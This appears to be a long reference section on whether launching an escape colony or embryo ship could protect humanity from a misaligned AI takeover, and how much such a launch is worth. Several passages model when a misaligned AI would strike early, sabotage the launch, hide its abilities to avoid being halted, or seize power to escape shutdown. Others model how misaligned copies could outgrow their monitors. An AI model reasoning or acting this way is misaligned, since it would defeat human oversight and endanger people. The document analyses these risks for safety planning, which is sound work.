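
The seed's chance of survival is a poor measure of its value, because many of the AIs that would spare it would also spare people on Earth. Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction at 25%. About 15 percentage points of that come from industrial expansion, which would probably reach the settlers too, and four come from AIs that actively want humans dead, which would hunt the settlers. Roughly five come from killing during the takeover. A seed should help most in that case, if a fairly weak AI kills everyone on Earth to be sure of winning and later has no reason to fear the few who escaped.

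Suppose a seed survives half of those takeovers, none of the other takeovers that cause extinction on Earth, and 60% of the takeovers that leave people alive there. Only the breakdown of extinction risk is Greenblatt's. The seed would then survive nearly half of all takeovers but save humanity from extinction in only about one in 40. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, extinction on Earth is much more likely, but mainly because the AI would consume whatever it could reach, which would also threaten the seed.

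A dangerous voyage might be worth it even if people on Earth survived, because settlers whom the AI truly left alone could govern themselves. The survivors in Greenblatt's scenario might live in shelters with no say in their future, and Soares thinks the best they could hope for is a life "something like zoo animals".

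## Whether a launch would provoke the AI or speed its expansion

A launch could harm the people left on Earth even if the seed got away. An AI that was biding its time might take over sooner, or hurry into space before the seed could claim territory there. The seed could also become dangerous itself, perhaps to an Earth where AI had turned out well. Much of the writing on that last danger concerns human colonies rather than AI, and applies here only by analogy. (The calculations below are this reference's own unless they name a source.)

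### An AI that is waiting

Suppose a misaligned AI could try to take over now but would have a better chance later. If people are preparing a seed, waiting has a price, because the seed might escape and cost the AI some of what it hoped to control. Let P₁ be the AI's chance of winning now, P₂ its chance later, and L the share of the value it expects to lose to an escaped seed if it waits. If striking now would stop the launch, the AI strikes when

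P₁ > P₂(1 − L), which means L > 1 − P₁/P₂

With chances of 0.80 now and 0.95 later, L must exceed about 0.16. If a successful seed would deprive the AI of half of everything, the seed would need about a one-in-three chance of success to provoke an early strike. The fusion embryo ship has a far lower chance, since a fast pursuer would beat it to the nearest star even if the ship had a 50-year head start, so launching it would do little to provoke the AI. Anything that improves a seed's chances also gives the AI more reason to stop it.

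Whether a launch would provoke the AI also depends on how ready it is to strike. If its chance of winning now were only 0.50, L would have to exceed 0.47 to provoke it, but at 0.94 an L of about 0.01 would be enough. A launch would therefore most easily provoke an AI that would have struck soon anyway.

The formula assumes that an early strike prevents the whole loss. If the seed has already left and nothing can catch it, the AI loses the same amount whenever it strikes, so the seed gives it no reason to hurry. The dangerous time is between the AI learning of the plan and the launch. During that time, though, the AI could sabotage the seed instead. An open strike with a 0.80 chance of winning carries a 0.20 chance of losing everything, while planting a hidden flaw in the guidance software might carry almost no risk. Sabotage would make an early takeover less likely, but it would also cause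 the seed to fail.

Research on the causes of war explains why a deadline is dangerous. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this research to AIs about as powerful as humanity. War becomes more likely when one side is gaining power, because the other side may attack before it falls too far behind. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 for this reason. Sudden shifts in power are more dangerous than gradual ones, which leave time to bargain. Goldstein mainly considers humans attacking a rising AI, or the AI striking first because it expects them to. But a launch would also shift power suddenly, against the AI. The day before launch, the AI might be able to stop the seed by corrupting a file, whereas a year later it would need an interstellar spacecraft.

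People could offer to cancel the launch if the AI promised to treat them well, but the AI could break its promise once it was stronger. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models a related problem, in which humans can halt the development of a more powerful AI. In the model, they halt it if they expect a worse deal afterwards, even when both sides would gain from continuing under a binding promise. Mohseni concludes that people should build ways of binding the AI while they still have leverage over it.

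The threat of a launch might give humans some leverage over the AI. In Mohseni's model, an AI that neither needs humans nor cares about them leaves them as well off as they were before AI only if they can do enough damage to it. A seed that could grow into a serious rival might do that much damage, but the same damage would matter less as the AI's output grew. The AI would also have a reason to remove the threat before anyone could carry it out.

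Mohseni also shows that if people halt any AI they find to be highly capable, a capable AI may do better by hiding its abilities, whatever its goals. This is one more reason to launch on a fixed date rather than wait for a warning.

### The launch as a warning

Even a hopeless seed could provoke the AI by showing that people had stopped trusting it. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers an AI that earns a reward r in each period but has a chance p of permanent shutdown. It can end that danger by taking over, at a one-off cost C. With δ again standing for the AI's patience, it gains by taking over when

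δr/(1 − δ) − C > r/(1 − δ(1 − p))

With δ at 0.99 and p at 1%, obedience is worth about 50 periods of reward, while takeover is worth 99 minus what the AI loses by carrying it out. The AI therefore takes over if that loss is below about 49 periods. If the launch alarmed people enough to raise p to 2%, the AI would accept a loss of up to 65. If p were zero, it would gain nothing from taking over, however small the loss.

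Saklakov's model of AI does not cover launches, and it assumes that a takeover always succeeds. It therefore applies better to a superintelligence than to a weaker AI deciding whether to risk an attempt. A strict new safety law might also alarm the AI just as much as a seed launch.

### When an early strike helps people

An AI has other reasons to hurry. The online essay *Can the AI afford to wait* points out that if an AI waits, further training might change its goals, or its developers might replace it with another model. An AI with an unusual goal would then lose its only chance to pursue that goal. According to the essay, such an AI would weigh this risk against the better chance of success it would gain by waiting, and the first AI able to attempt a takeover might still be worse than people at many tasks. One commenter thought premature attacks were very likely because AIs would be overconfident,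 while another expected any AI with even a 5% chance of success to be fairly rational.

Let m be the chance that people change or replace the AI before it acts. The AI now strikes early if

P₁ > P₂(1 − m)(1 − L)

If m is 10% and the other odds are the same as before, an AI that waits would have a 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, chance of taking control. Striking early would give it an 80% chance, so without a seed it waits. A seed would make it strike early if L exceeded about 0.06, and its chance of taking control would then fall from 85.5% to 80%.

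This result holds for any numbers in the model. If a seed leads the AI to strike instead of wait, the AI must be striking with worse odds than it would have had by waiting if no seed had been launched. People's chance of keeping control therefore goes up, as long as the AI has judged its odds correctly. A failed attempt would also warn everyone about later AIs.

An early strike would still do harm, because people would lose whatever good years they would have had before a later takeover, and an AI less sure of winning might kill more of them to improve its odds. The result also holds only if the AI plans to take over eventually. Another commenter on the essay argued that an AI weaker than the rest of the world combined would probably first try less violent ways of getting what it wanted. If such an AI had been content to trade or negotiate and a launch convinced it to fight, its chance of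 taking control would rise from almost nothing to 80%. Provoking an AI is therefore most harmful when it would otherwise have left people in charge.

### The price of waiting to expand

After a takeover, an AI without rivals would have little need to rush into space. By Ord's figures, it would lose three galaxies out of 20 billion for each year it waited. Stars would also burn fuel, and the Sun uses roughly one ten-billionth of its lifetime supply each year. Counting both losses, an AI should be willing to wait about 4,000 years if doing so lowered the chance of a ruinous mistake by one in a million.

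John Danaher's *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) summarises a similar argument that Nick Bostrom has made about human settlement. If the universe could support a vast number of worthwhile lives, every second of delay wastes some of them. An AI would also lose a huge amount in absolute terms with each year of delay, since three galaxies contain some 300 billion stars. But an AI choosing when to leave has to compare this loss with everything it could lose by leaving too soon.

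If humans launched a self-replicating seed, the AI would lose more by delaying its expansion, because the seed could claim galaxies that the AI might otherwise have had. The table uses the border geometry from the section on cosmic expansion. It assumes that the seed leaves 30 years before the AI's front, that both travel at almost the speed of light, and that each side keeps whatever it reaches first.

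| Where the seed starts copying itself | Share of reachable galaxies it claims | Further loss for each year the AI waits |
|---|---|---|
| No seed | None | 1 in 7 billion |
| 6 million light-years away | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 12 million |
| 1,000 light-years away | 1.5% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 100 light-years away | 15% | 1 in 200 |

A seed that starts copying itself closer to Earth claims more because it spreads in more directions before the AI's machines pass it. The 15% in the last row is almost enough to provoke an early takeover in the first example.

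A seed this fast could be disastrous for people on Earth. Moving everyone into shelters would delay the AI by a month. Without the seed, the AI would lose one part in 80 billion of its resources by waiting, but if the seed started copying itself 100 light-years away, it would lose about one part in 2,400. An AI willing to give up a millionth of its resources for humans would accept the delay without the seed, but not with it.

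Nobody could build such a seed before a takeover. The slower settlers in the earlier example, even with a 1,000-year lead, would reach only the 3,000 or so stars within about 56 light-years of Earth. Losing those stars would hardly matter to the AI. It would have a stronger reason to act because the settlers might build a rival AI, and it could send a few pursuers to prevent that. The seed would speed up the AI's wider expansion mainly if the AI did not know where the seed had gone and sent machines to every nearby star to look for it.

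An AI might also expand at once whether or not humans launched a seed. If it had a large industry in space, the first probes would take up almost none of its capacity, and an AI with an open-ended goal would want more resources. In that case a launch could hardly speed up its expansion. The AI's strongest reason to wait may be the difficulty of controlling distant copies. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) recommends that a civilisation delay its first probes until it has decided what rules they should enforce, and perhaps until it knows what technologies are possible. An AI that worried about its copies developing different goals might do the same, and a launch would change the timing most for an AI this cautious.

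Competition could also waste resources. Forethought warns that if anyone can keep whatever they reach first, everyone has a reason to use more and more energy to push probes closer to the speed of light. Raising a probe's Lorentz factor from 7 to 20 takes about three times as much energy but increases its speed by only about 1%. In the worst case, the race could use up much of what they were trying to claim.

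### Dangers on board

An embryo ship's caretaker would have to be a capable AI, and it could be misaligned too. If people on Earth later learned to make AI safe, the older, less trustworthy AI on the ship would still be out of their reach. Sending more seeds raises the chance that at least one succeeds, but also the chance that at least one carries a dangerous AI. If each seed had an independent 5% chance of carrying one, ten seeds would have about a 40% chance of including at least one.

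Even a caretaker that began with good goals might not keep them as it made copies. Mohseni considers a population of AIs in which aligned versions leave a share x of their resources to humans and misaligned ones keep everything. Monitors detect a misaligned version with probability q and take away a fraction s of its resources. If AIs multiply in proportion to the resources they keep, the misaligned versions spread whenever

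s × q < x

Suppose aligned AIs leave 10% of their resources to humans and monitors take 30% from any misaligned AI they catch. If the monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs, the expected penalty is 15%, which is more than the 10% that aligned AIs give up, so the misaligned versions die out. If they catch only a fifth, the penalty is 6% and the misaligned versions take over. If the monitors come from the same AI population, as they probably would on a ship with no adults, detection gets worse as misalignment spreads. If they would catch half when all monitors are aligned, misaligned versions take over once they exceed a third of the population. On Earth, people might be able to bring in outside monitors before then, but they couldn't do so on a ship light-years away.

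The seed's launcher would be another danger, because the AI could seize it. The middle case for the head start assumes that the AI needs five years to build up in space, and a captured launcher could save it much of that time. If the AI used the proposed Starshot laser to fire a one-gram craft at the embryo ship a year after the ship left, the craft would catch up in about four months and hit with the energy of 240 tonnes of TNT. Such a small craft would have great difficulty steering, but the AI could send thousands.

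A fast ship is also a weapon. *Colder Wars*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, quotes the science fiction author Larry Niven's rule that the better an engine drives a ship, the better a weapon it makes. At 0.05c, the embryo ship would have as much kinetic energy as 27 billion tonnes of TNT. People on Earth would have to trust its passengers and its caretaker never to send anything similar back.

### A first strike between planets

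The writer Forrest Landry argues that even a colony on Mars would lead to a devastating war. Remmelt (2023) introduced the argument to an online forum in *Why a Mars colony would lead to a first strike situation*. In Landry's account, communication delays would cause the two planets' cultures and technologies to drift apart. Eventually neither planet could keep track of the other's weapons, although each would know that the other could destroy it without warning. One would then attack first. Landry was writing about two human planets rather than an AI.

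Critics in the discussion doubted every step of the argument. One pointed out that messages between Britain and Australia once took months, yet Australians showed no wish to attack Britain. People on Earth and Mars could watch the same news, study at each other's universities and exchange weapons inspectors. Landry replied that small differences would become large over hundreds or thousands of years, and that technology makes cultures change faster than they did under old empires. Another critic thought one planet might be advanced enough to watch the other, or both might reach the limits of technology and stop diverging. A third objected mainly to Landry's certainty about events so far in the future.

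Commenters on *Why a Mars colony would lead to a first strike situation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disagreed about whether a first strike would work. Some thought it would fail because defenders would see an approaching fleet days or months ahead. One replied that a single ship could release thousands of nuclear weapons among thousands of decoys, or spread a deadly virus two days before the bombs arrived so that people would carry it into their shelters.

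The most convincing criticisms depend on Mars being close enough for exchange students and weapons inspectors to visit, and Proxima Centauri is too far away for that. Landry's argument is therefore stronger for an interstellar seed than for the Mars colony it was about. But it only works if each side can destroy the other, and it would be a long time before a few hundred settlers could threaten an Earth run by a superintelligence. According to Nautilus, even a Mars colony would be too fragile to start a war until people had made the whole planet habitable. The magazine also describes the astrobiologist Charles Cockell's view that the threat of mutual destruction could keep the peace between planets.

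Gwern thinks this kind of deterrence would fail between star systems. An attacker could push an asteroid or comet at its target, or even take one from a third system, and the victims might not know whom to punish. Gwern acknowledges that a planet can have bigger lasers and more armour than any attacking fleet, but an asteroid could carry its own lasers and would only have to survive until it hit.

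This argument is also about human powers, but applied to seeds it suggests that launching one might be safer than launching many. If only one group had ever left Earth, the AI would know whom to blame for an attack, so the settlers would have good reason not to start one. With a hundred seeds, the AI might be unable to tell which was responsible and might decide to hunt them all.

### Torres and Ćirković on space colonies

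The philosopher Émile Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, made a broader case against space settlement in a journal article and a shorter version for Nautilus in 2018. Torres argued that settlers on different worlds would evolve into different species, mostly by altering their own bodies and minds, and that their beliefs would diverge too. These groups would struggle to understand one another, which would make trust difficult. Each would see the others' defences as preparation for an attack and arm itself in response, even if all of them wanted peace.

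Governments prevent spirals of fear and pre-emptive attack within countries, but no government could police several star systems when a message to a planet 20 light-years away takes 20 years to arrive. Torres also expects deterrence to fail because victims often would not know who had attacked them and new weapons tend to appear before defences against them. A group might then attack just because its neighbour could become dangerous one day. Torres concludes that the longer people delay settling space, the better.

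Danaher points out that the argument shows only that a terrible war would be possible. Isolated colonies might be less likely to fight, since they would have their own resources and little reason to care about neighbours 200 light-years away. Danaher also distrusts reasoning that treats a remote possibility of catastrophe as decisive, because people who think this way are the most likely to attack someone who has done nothing. The AI in the earlier example reasoned this way when it sent a pursuer because of a one-in-a-million threat.

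In a longer reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković argues that human aggression comes from natural selection, so beings that had moved beyond biology might not share it. He also argues that war between stars would be a poor way to gain anything, because attackers would have to bring all their supplies, defenders could destroy whatever the attackers had come to take, and billions of undefended stars would be available elsewhere. A weapon able to scatter the Milky Way's stars would need all the energy in more than 3,000 Suns.

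Ćirković adds that groups on Earth will also diverge as people alter themselves, and that attacking one another would be easier there. Preventing this divergence would take a repressive government, which could itself cause great suffering.

Both were writing about future humans and their descendants. In his reply, Ćirković argues that defenders have the advantage unless the attacker has far better technology, which he considers very unlikely between human groups. A superintelligence, however, would have far better technology than a young colony. The reply is therefore a good reason to doubt that settlers would conquer a well-run Earth, but little reason to think they would be safe from a hostile AI. The AI would not need inherited aggression to attack, as it might simply want to prevent a rival.

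### Stone's argument about independent colonies

In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jordan Stone argues that settling other stars protects people from asteroids and nuclear war but exposes them to dangers that could spread across a galaxy. These include hostile self-replicating machines, hostile superintelligence, and vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the laws of physics that would destroy everything in a bubble growing at the speed of light. Stone gives a 50% chance that vacuum decay is possible. Stone also thinks a hostile superintelligence could destroy a galactic civilisation even if people elsewhere had already built a safe superintelligence, because destroying is easier than defending.

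The argument rests on the number of independent colonies. If each of n colonies has a chance p of causing such a disaster in any year, the chance of at least one within t years is

1 − (1 − p)^(nt)

If each colony had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of causing a disaster, a single colony would be nearly harmless, but 100 million colonies would have about a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster within ten years.

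Stone's conclusion depends on the yearly risk never falling close to zero. More colonies cannot cause vacuum decay if physics rules it out, and civilisations might also become safer as they age. Under the formula, a seed adds fairly little risk at first because it creates only one colony. The risk grows later if that colony settles other stars and its descendants stop answering to anyone. Stone's argument is partly about AI, but it concerns a galaxy full of settlers rather than people escaping a takeover.

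### A supervisor on every probe

To guard against such dangers, Forethought proposes putting a superintelligent "nightwatchman" on every probe that leaves the solar system. This AI would keep enough power to overrule everyone in the new colony, but would enforce only a short set of rules and otherwise let the settlers live as they liked. It would stop the colony from seizing other people's resources, causing enormous suffering or doing anything that might destroy the universe. Any probes the colony sent out would have to carry copies of it.

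Forethought describes several drawbacks to the proposal for AI nightwatchmen. They could lock in bad rules for billions of years, and would have to watch much of what people did. If they all had the same design, one flaw could affect every colony, but using several designs would make it more likely that at least one was faulty. Forethought says it would probably oppose the plan without a guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the agreed rules.

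A seed fleeing a misaligned AI could not meet this standard. Its builders would have to launch it before anyone could build a superintelligence that deserved such trust, and if they could build one themselves, they would have much less reason to launch. The launch would therefore be the kind of unsupervised settlement that Forethought wants to prevent.

The colony might not stay unsupervised for long if Earth's AI turned out well. Stone notes that early missions would be slow, so people with better ships could probably catch up and invite the settlers to join whatever system of government Earth had agreed on. A friendly craft travelling at 0.5c could leave decades after the embryo ship and still reach Proxima Centauri before the settlers.

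## Whether a launch is worth attempting

A seed that will probably fail could still be worth launching if failure costs little and success would save the species. The best case for trying also relies on the old argument for settling other worlds as insurance. (The calculations below are this reference's own unless they name a source.)

### Garrett's argument for spreading out

Astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024) suggests that AI may be the reason. It may be a "great filter", a barrier that stops nearly every civilisation from spreading through space. Garrett supposes that civilisations develop superintelligence while they still live on one planet, where a single failure can kill everyone. If they had several independent settlements, an AI disaster might destroy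 one and spare the others, which could learn from it. They could also test advanced AI at remote outposts without risking the whole species.

To see whether this fits the silence, Garrett uses the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the Milky Way that are sending radio signals. With optimistic values for how often life and intelligence arise, the equation reduces to

N = 0.01 × L

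where L is the number of years a civilisation goes on transmitting. If AI ends most civilisations after 100 to 200 years, only one or two exist at a time, and astronomers would probably miss them. However, Garrett notes that biologists often prefer values many orders of magnitude lower. With those, the galaxy would be silent even if AI were harmless, so the silence is weak evidence that AI is dangerous.

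Garrett also admits that AI is advancing much faster than spaceflight. He thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, whereas a self-sustaining civilisation on several planets may take many decades or centuries. *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (Gottlieb, 2023) cites an estimate that a Mars colony would need at least a hundred years before it could feed a million people. Settlements would therefore begin to offer protection long after the danger arrived, unless people slowed AI down or used it to speed up settlement. Garrett expects AI to be a key tool for settling space, so the settlers would depend on it.

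A more basic objection is that AI can travel through space more easily than people can. Garrett himself calls machine civilisations "especially well-adapted to space exploration". *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasons people give for their opinions about AI risk, includes four speakers who expect machines to carry life or a human legacy beyond Earth because machines can hibernate and repair themselves. The speakers count this as a benefit of AI, but it means the machines a seed is fleeing would be better suited to the journey than its passengers.

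The AI might leave Earth before the probes do. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) extends Saklakov's model of when an AI gains by taking over. It adds the option for the AI to gradually build an independent industry in space, which could make fighting humans less attractive. That would be good for people on Earth, but settlers might find the AI already at their destination.

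The objection also exposes a gap in Garrett's explanation of the silence. If AIs usually outlived the civilisations they destroyed, some should have spread across the galaxy, and astronomers should see signs of them. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) raises the similar difficulty that a civilisation with AI and automated industry would probably send out at least quiet probes or archives. Garrett's filter explains the silence best if the AI dies too. In an article for The Conversation, he describes how rival military AIs could fight a war that destroys both humanity and themselves. A distant colony could survive that war because no AI would be left to pursue it.

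### When distance helps

Beckstead (2015) argues in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* that a refuge helps only if a catastrophe happens, the people in the refuge survive it, and they can help civilisation recover in a way that other survivors could not. He thinks most catastrophes would not meet all of these conditions. Some would leave so many people alive that the refuge would add little, while others would destroy the refuge as well. He puts runaway AI in the second group because it could easily kill any survivors.

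Leaving Earth could protect people from AI-caused disasters that stay there, such as a pandemic that somebody designs with AI's help. The trip to Mars usually takes six months or more, long enough for most infections to become apparent, so the spacecraft would serve as a quarantine. But to kill everyone on Earth, a pandemic would also have to reach submarine crews, who can stay underwater for more than 90 days, and over 100 peoples who live with little or no outside contact. Beckstead thinks it would take a special effort to infect them all. AI could make such an effort easier, which strengthens the case for a colony somewhat.

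In a war fought with AI, a Mars colony might not be a target. Gottlieb (2019) makes the same point about nuclear war in *Space Colonization and Existential Risk*. A nuclear war could happen on Mars, but one on Earth need not spread there. Wars rarely come close to killing everyone, though. Beckstead cites a 1979 US government estimate that an all-out nuclear war would kill 35–77% of Americans and 20–40% of Russians within 30 days. With that many survivors, the colony would be useful mainly for its skills and equipment, if it could send them back to Earth.

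Distance would help most against the weaker kind of AI described earlier, which stops working when its power stations fail. If that happened after ten years, settlers with 15 years of food and spare parts could return to Earth without having become fully self-sufficient.

An AI that kept working but never left Earth would be harder to avoid, because it could still transmit itself to settlements by radio. Ord wrote in *The Precipice* that the risk from misaligned AI is "almost completely correlated" across planets, so that if it strikes one, it will probably strike them all. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that an AI sent by radio needs someone to receive it. Among many settlements, a few would probably cut off contact, perhaps for religious reasons or for fear of receiving such an AI.

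One commenter answered that an AI could send killer probes, which would be much easier than sending colonists. The original poster thought an AI would need strange motives to hunt down isolated colonists, and that they might see the probe coming. The commenter replied that an AI with no reason to attack a colony on Pluto would have little reason to kill isolated islanders on Earth either. This is a good argument against expecting an AI to exterminate everyone on Earth and then ignore the other planets. It is weaker if the AI kills people on Earth only as a side effect of its industry, since the colony would be out of the way.

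A base on the Moon or Mars would be far enough away to escape any of these disasters, and its people could come back. Interstellar distance adds protection only against an AI that takes over the solar system and then stops, or that ignores whatever has already left. It helps least against a superintelligence that lasts and keeps expanding.

### The warm scarf

In Arbital's *Establishing a permanent off-Earth colony would be a useful way to mitigate*, a discussion on a website where people recorded how strongly they agreed with a claim, one participant said a colony would be "about as useful as a warm scarf" for reducing the risk of extinction from AI. The same participant thought a colony could still help with pandemics, nuclear war and some unforeseen dangers. Another had seen no significant disagreement on the point about AI. The dispute was over whether people could get similar protection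 on Earth for much less money.

Paul Christiano agreed that a colony would not directly reduce the risk from AI, but thought it could help indirectly, as better government or public debate could. He expected settlements beyond Earth to improve institutions over the long term, as he thought European colonisation of North America had done.

Eric Bruylant argued that a colony might build safer AI. A colony could choose its settlers and design its institutions from scratch. Bruylant thought that charging people half a million dollars to go might produce an unusually high concentration of talented people focused on important problems. Given enough time, they would have a good chance of building the first AI able to improve itself repeatedly, and they might cooperate on safety better than teams on Earth do.

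Both replies depend on having a lot of time. The first lasting English colony in North America was founded in 1607, 180 years before the US Constitution was written. Bruylant did not recommend paying for a colony. He was about 77% confident that colonies would come too late to reduce the risk from AI, and about 96% confident that better ways to reduce it already existed. Other participants doubted that AI researchers would want to go to Mars, and suggested that a like-minded group could move to another country instead.

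A colony that stays in touch with Earth would also bring these benefits. A seed that flees in silence cannot improve anyone's institutions, and any safe AI its passengers build light-years away will be no use to the people they left behind. The scarf comparison is fair for a colony facing an expanding superintelligence, but too harsh for one facing an AI-made plague.

### An expected-value example

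The following example uses invented numbers to show how a small chance of success compares with a small risk of harm. Let q be the chance of a takeover, s the chance that the seed survives one, and v the value of its future compared with a good future for everyone, which counts as 1. A takeover with no surviving seed counts as 0. The benefit of launching is

q × s × v

Suppose the chance of a takeover is 0.2, the seed has one chance in 10,000 of surviving, and its future would be a tenth as valuable as a good one. The benefit is then

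0.2 × 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.000002

or two in a million. If launching also raises the chance of a takeover by Δ, it puts that much of a good future at risk, so it does more harm than good when Δ is greater than about two in a million.

A two-in-a-million chance of securing a good future may still be worth a great deal. Gottlieb's 2023 chapter uses an estimate, from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, of at least 10¹⁵ people still to come. If a good future held that many, the launch would be worth as much as two billion lives. This is probably the most persuasive argument for trying, but by the same calculation, a launch that raised the chance of a takeover by three in a million would lose three billion lives. The size of the future makes the decision more important but doesn't change which choice is better.

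A launch could easily raise the risk by that much. Suppose a billion dollars of safety research lowers the chance of a takeover by one percentage point, and each dollar contributes equally. Taking $1 million from this research would raise the risk by ten in a million, five times the benefit of the seed. The table shows how far each number would have to change, with the others held fixed, for such a launch to break even.

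| Input | Starting value | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of takeover | 20% | 100% |
| Chance that the seed survives | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Value of the seed's future | A tenth of a good future | Half of a good future |
| Rise in takeover risk | 10 in a million | 2 in a million |

Greater pessimism about AI would, by itself, make the launch worthwhile only if takeover were certain. Nobody could then raise the risk any further, so any chance of a decent life for the passengers would be worth having. The seed's chance of survival matters much more because it has the most room to improve. If each of the first four conditions in the opening section had a 30% chance, the seed's chance would be about 0.8% and the benefit 160 in a million, easily enough to justify the launch. But the 30% is only an assumption, and the race to the nearest star suggests a far lower figure for the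 embryo ship.

Two other changes would make launching look worse. If a quarter of takeovers killed everyone, as Greenblatt estimates, and survivors of the other takeovers had futures as good as the seed's, the seed would add value only in that quarter, and its benefit would drop to one in two million. The value of the seed's future, v, could also be negative, for example if children grew up under a cruel caretaker, and launching would then do harm even if it cost nothing. Gottlieb (2022), in *Discounting, Buck-Passing, and Existential Risk Mitigation*, warns that, without changes to institutions, space colonies may be most likely to appear under the conditions that carry the greatest risk of vast suffering.

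A launch might instead lower the chance of a takeover. If it alarmed governments into regulating AI and cut the risk from 20% to 19%, the gain would be 5,000 times the seed's direct benefit. Christiano's and Bruylant's arguments are about this kind of effect. But a public campaign could raise the same alarm without a spacecraft. A launch could also convince people that the disaster is unavoidable. A commenter on a post by Sandberg about settling Mars feared that people who believed this would compete for places in the lifeboat instead of cooperating to prevent the disaster.

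### The same money spent on Earth

In *The goodness of being multi-planetary*, a post on Practical Ethics, Sandberg defends refuges in space but is unsure that they are the best use of money. Refuges on Earth would cost much less, but Mars offers better isolation. A refuge anywhere can protect people from dangers that nobody thought to prevent. A hostile AI is unlikely to leave one world alone, but Sandberg thinks people spread across the solar system might have more time to respond. He also suggests that working out what to do may be more urgent than settling Mars.

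*Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?* (Nick D and Rob S, 2019) compares the prices of refuges on Mars and on Earth. One author initially favoured refuges in space and the other favoured Earth. They scaled Musk's estimate of $100 billion to $10 trillion for a Mars city of a million people down to 16,000 people, which gave $1.6 billion to $160 billion for transport alone, or $100,000 to $10 million a person. A building on Earth for the same number would cost about $1 billion, or about $60,000 a person, before the equipment for food and power.

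The comparison probably makes Mars look better than it is. Musk chose a million people because he thought a self-sustaining city needed that many, so a settlement of 16,000 might depend on Earth forever. Help is also much closer on Earth. When eight people sealed themselves inside Biosphere 2, a large greenhouse in Arizona, oxygen fell from 20.9% of the air to 14.5% in 16 months. Staff outside had to pump more in, which nobody could do for a seed.

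By the end, the advocate of space colonies agreed that people should build refuges on Earth first. The other author conceded that Mars had one advantage, which was that a government short of money could easily close a refuge on Earth but would find it very expensive to bring thousands of colonists home. They made an exception for rogue AI, because they thought a colony might survive it when a refuge on Earth would not. That exception holds if the AI fails or stays on Earth, but a superintelligence that keeps expanding would reach the colony too.

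People already have several kinds of refuge from pandemics and wars. Switzerland has bunkers for its whole population, with only a few months of food. China and Western Australia worked as refuges during the first two years of COVID-19, according to TerraDaily's *How will humans survive a global catastrophe?* (2022). *Islands as refuges for surviving* lists converted nuclear submarines among the most cost-effective options. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, think isolated refuges could keep some people alive through many kinds of disaster and let them rebuild. Beckstead suspects that preventing particular disasters, or adding to the world's stocks of food and skills, would do more good than any refuge.

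The next table compares the four ways of spending the money. The judgements in the last two columns are this reference's own.

| Option | Rough cost | AI-assisted pandemic or war | Lasting, expanding superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars settlement for 16,000 people | $1.6–160 billion for transport | Good protection if it can survive alone | Little protection |
| Refuge on Earth for 16,000 people | About $1 billion for the building | Good protection in most cases | Almost none |
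| Archive on a planned mission | From under $100,000 in launch costs | Could help survivors rebuild | Useful only if someone else finds it |
| Work to prevent a takeover | Any amount | Helps if it also limits misuse of AI | The only option that protects people on Earth |

Gottlieb's 2019 paper sketches an argument that people have a duty to colonise Mars. If people must ensure that humanity survives in the long term, they must take on whichever feasible projects make survival most likely, and settling Mars may be one of them. Gottlieb would not wait for a threat to appear, which he compares to waiting until one's deathbed to buy health insurance. But he says the argument needs a full comparison of Mars with other projects, such as reducing nuclear weapons.

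The argument for space colonies is weak when the threat is AI. Gottlieb acknowledges in later papers that misaligned AI could endanger every settlement at once, and that colonies protect only against risks that settlements do not share. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six, including a one in ten chance of one from misaligned AI. By those figures, even a colony that removed every other danger would leave about 60% of the risk. A duty to make survival as likely as possible would then favour working on AI safety before settling Mars.

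Efforts to prevent a takeover would only have to cut its chance from 20% to 19.9998% to match the seed in the worked example, and they would protect everyone, not just a crew. Garrett also ends his paper by calling for regulation of AI, although he expects countries to disagree about the rules and some to break them.

The money need not come from the safety research budget, however. Gottlieb repeats Ord's point that space settlement inspires people, so it may attract donors who would never pay for safety research, and may even increase the total. At the invented rate above, a $15 million craft like Fermi Explorer would raise the risk by 150 in a million if all its money came from safety research. If only 1% did, the risk would rise by 1.5 in a million, slightly less than the benefit of the seed. Where the engineers come from matters as much as where the money comes from, because a launch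 that hired people away from AI safety could do harm even if a billionaire paid for everything.

The cheapest option is to add an archive to a mission that is going anyway. In an interview published this month, Musk proposed storing human knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space, and named loss of control over AI as one of the dangers, according to the Russian news site Vesti (2026). The Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026) pointed out that he has not explained what would hold the data or how anyone would read it. Tens of millions of books and articles would fit on 29 kilograms of disks. Putting the disks into low Earth orbit would cost about $79,000, at the $2,720 a kilogram that Gottlieb gives for SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. Getting them to the Moon would cost far more.

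At the invented rate for safety research, a $79,000 archive would need about a 1 in 250,000 chance of bringing about a good future after a takeover to match spending the same money on that research. Those odds seem optimistic, because the archive's only likely readers would be aliens or other escapees. It would be much more useful after a plague or a war, when there would be survivors on Earth to read it, but a copy in a mountain vault would cost less and be easier for them to reach.
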